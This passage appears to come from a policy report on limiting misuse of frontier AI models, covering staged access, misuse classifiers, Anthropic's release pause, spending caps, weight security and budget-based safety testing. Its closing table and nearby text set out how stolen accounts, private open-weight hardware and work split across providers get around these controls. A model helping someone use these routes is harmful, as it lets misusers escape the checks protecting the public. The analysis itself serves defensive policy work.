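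On 10 November, Google made Carbon available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) confirms that this followed the limited release to cybersecurity companies. Those companies had 13 days with Carbon before the wider release, slightly less than the average time it took to fix one serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Carbon's introductory price per token was the same as that of Google's previous flagship, so once the restriction ended, misusers would not have to pay more per token for the additional ability.

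A larger programme protects more software but gives attackers more places to steal access. If each partner had a hypothetical, independent 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one such breach in a year would be about 39% with 50 partners and over 99% with 650. The risk is real, as the Russian-speaking group that wanted an unreleased Claude model attacked about thirty AI companies to reach it. The provider can cut off stolen access when it notices the theft, which it can't do with stolen weights.

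Providers can also lift some restrictions for people who prove that they need this. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use the company's models without certain safeguards against cyber misuse. The provider can then apply stricter filters to everyone else without stopping legitimate security work. Verified accounts are more valuable to thieves, so they need better protection than ordinary ones.

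### Misuse filters and Anthropic's pause

Most people get access to a model without a background check, so providers rely on misuse filters, or classifiers, which are separate programs that examine requests and answers and can block them. Ansari finds that the four companies in the taxonomy use different designs. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, OpenAI offers customers a free checking service, and Google lets customers adjust the strictness for several categories of content. Filters that customers control mainly help honest businesses police their own users, so the provider also needs its own filters for customers who mean harm.

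A long attack gives a provider's filter more chances to catch it. If a filter had an independent 1% chance of catching an attack at each request, it would catch 95% of attacks that took 300 requests, but only about 10% of those that took ten. The actual advantage is smaller, because a filter that misses one request in a series will probably miss similar ones. Still, a misuser who makes up for a weaker model with more inference risks discovery if a provider runs that model. Better training can reduce this risk because a stronger model may finish the same task in fewer steps.

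In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its filters weren't good enough for its next models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them.

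The pause keeps finished models from the public and has no announced end date, but Anthropic's current models remain available. Johnson's article partly merges the pause with a separate decision to delay pre-training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

How much the pause reduces misuse depends on which other models people can use. Google released Carbon to everyone in the same month, and open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. A pause of a few months by one company therefore mostly denies misusers the abilities that its new models have and no public model does. Johnson reports that Amodei wants to encourage other companies to support a wider halt and doesn't intend to let competitors overtake Anthropic.

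### Limits on speed and spending

Providers already limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute and let customers cap their own spending. At the lowest limit that Ansari lists for Anthropic, someone with a new account would need about 56 hours to carry out an attack that reads 100 million tokens. But OpenAI's highest standard tier opens to customers who have paid $1,000 in total, which any criminal group can afford.

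A spending cap helps more when somebody steals a customer's key. At AISI's rate, a cap of $500 a month would limit the thief to five runs of 100 million tokens each month. The cap would limit the customer's losses and end long campaigns early, but one successful run may be all an attacker needs. A cap low enough to prevent even one such run would also stop ordinary programmers from using AI agents.

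### Protecting the weights

All these measures depend on the provider running the model. If someone steals the weights, the thief can run them elsewhere without filters, caps or records.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights". The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety work. Amodei denied that any particular incident had prompted the delay. Improving security before training starts makes sense because the weights become valuable to a thief before the model is released, and later improvements can't recover a stolen copy.

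Among those who might misuse a model, a state is the most likely to gain from stealing its weights, because it can supply the chips to run the model and may be willing to spend years on the operation. A lone attacker would find it much easier to steal an access key, which gives access to the same model but with the provider's filters in place.

### Testing at an attacker's budget

Developers use safety tests to decide which of these controls a model needs. If extra inference compute keeps improving a model's results, no test can establish the most it could do. Goemans and colleagues recommend instead estimating what someone with given resources could get from the model in a given time.

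The table applies this to RAND's scale of attackers, at AISI's price of $85 per 100 million tokens. The last column is a developer's cost of giving a model the attacker's whole budget on each of 100 test tasks.

| Misuser | Budget | Tokens | Cost of 100 test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | $1,000 | 1.2 billion | $100,000 |
| Lone professional | $10,000 | 12 billion | $1 million |
| Criminal group | $1 million | 1.2 trillion | $100 million |
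| State, standard operation | $10 million | 12 trillion | $1 billion |

A large developer can easily afford to test at the budgets in the first two rows. Even the first budget allows about 24 times as many tokens as the 50 million that AISI gave each attempt in its March experiment. Testing at the budget of a criminal group or a state would cost too much, so developers have to estimate those results from smaller tests.

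Model providers need to measure success at several token budgets and publish all the results, because a test at a single budget can be misleading. Suppose one model succeeds on 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 45% with 50 million, while another goes from 20% to 60% over the same range. A test at 1 million tokens would make the first model look more dangerous, although the second is more dangerous in the hands of anyone who can spend $50 on 50 million tokens.

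Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising for inference because its effects follow fairly regular trends, but forecasts soon become unreliable beyond the tested budgets. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, or about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, the rate would reach about 54% at the amateur's budget, 72% at the professional's and an impossible 108% at the criminal group's. The success rate must therefore level off at some point, and only tests at larger budgets can show where.

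Attackers with stolen keys can use more compute than they could pay for themselves, so a test that stops at $1,000 may be too small even for amateurs. Testers should also consider how much time an attacker has, because someone whose stolen key will stop working in three weeks can't use it to finish a six-month search.

A model's test results can become outdated after release even if its weights stay the same. Someone may build a better scaffold, or a price cut may let users buy more tokens with the same budget. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public rankings and code-sharing sites for new methods and retest their models when one appears. They admit that developers may still not anticipate everything users find.

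If a retest finds a new danger, a provider that runs the model can tighten its filters or restrict access, but a developer that has published the weights cannot. Developers of open-weight models therefore need a larger safety margin before release, and should test with a budget large enough to account for cheaper inference and better scaffolds in later years.

Outside testers can check whether a company chose a realistic budget. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in staff from METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture and given them "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei wants legislation to require testing, audits and evaluators of this kind.

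### Private hardware, stolen accounts and split work

The controls on running models have different weaknesses:

| Control | Open weights on private hardware | Stolen account | Work split between providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | No provider to make them | Identify the victim, not the thief | Work only where providers make them |
| Content filters | The user can remove them | Still work | Each covers only part of the task |
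| Usage monitoring | Nobody can see the usage | Works if the thief's use looks different from the owner's | Each provider sees less usage |
| Staged access | No effect after the weights are public | The thief gets the owner's access | Works for each restricted model |
| Spending caps | No bill to cap | Limit the theft | Each covers only one account |

Open-weight models bypass the most controls, but few people can afford to run the best ones privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 16 data-centre chips to run comfortably. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $480,000, which is nearly half of a criminal group's budget and far more than a lone professional could pay. Most people who want to run that model therefore have to rent chips or use somebody else's service, where a cloud company can at least check who they are. These checks don't cover smaller models that fit on a home computer.

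Sharing information between providers could help when an attacker uses several of them. Unit 42 investigated an attacker who continued with DeepSeek after OpenAI refused their requests. If providers warned each other about such accounts, a refusal by one could lead others to refuse too. The companies would first have to settle what customer data they may lawfully share, and providers in rival countries may not cooperate at all.

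Ansari describes a harder case, in which independently owned machines in a network each do part of the inference for a single request. A rule in one country may then cover only part of the work. For models on private machines, Ansari falls back on controlling the chips, but export controls on large shipments do little about a single home computer.

Goemans and colleagues therefore also recommend making society better able to withstand misuse. To guard against biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' orders. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for federally funded researchers to use suppliers with strong screening. Screening works regardless of which model helped the customer or how much inference compute it used. For computer security, Anthropic recommends installing fixes faster, requiring more than a password to log in, and keeping detailed records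 of network activity.
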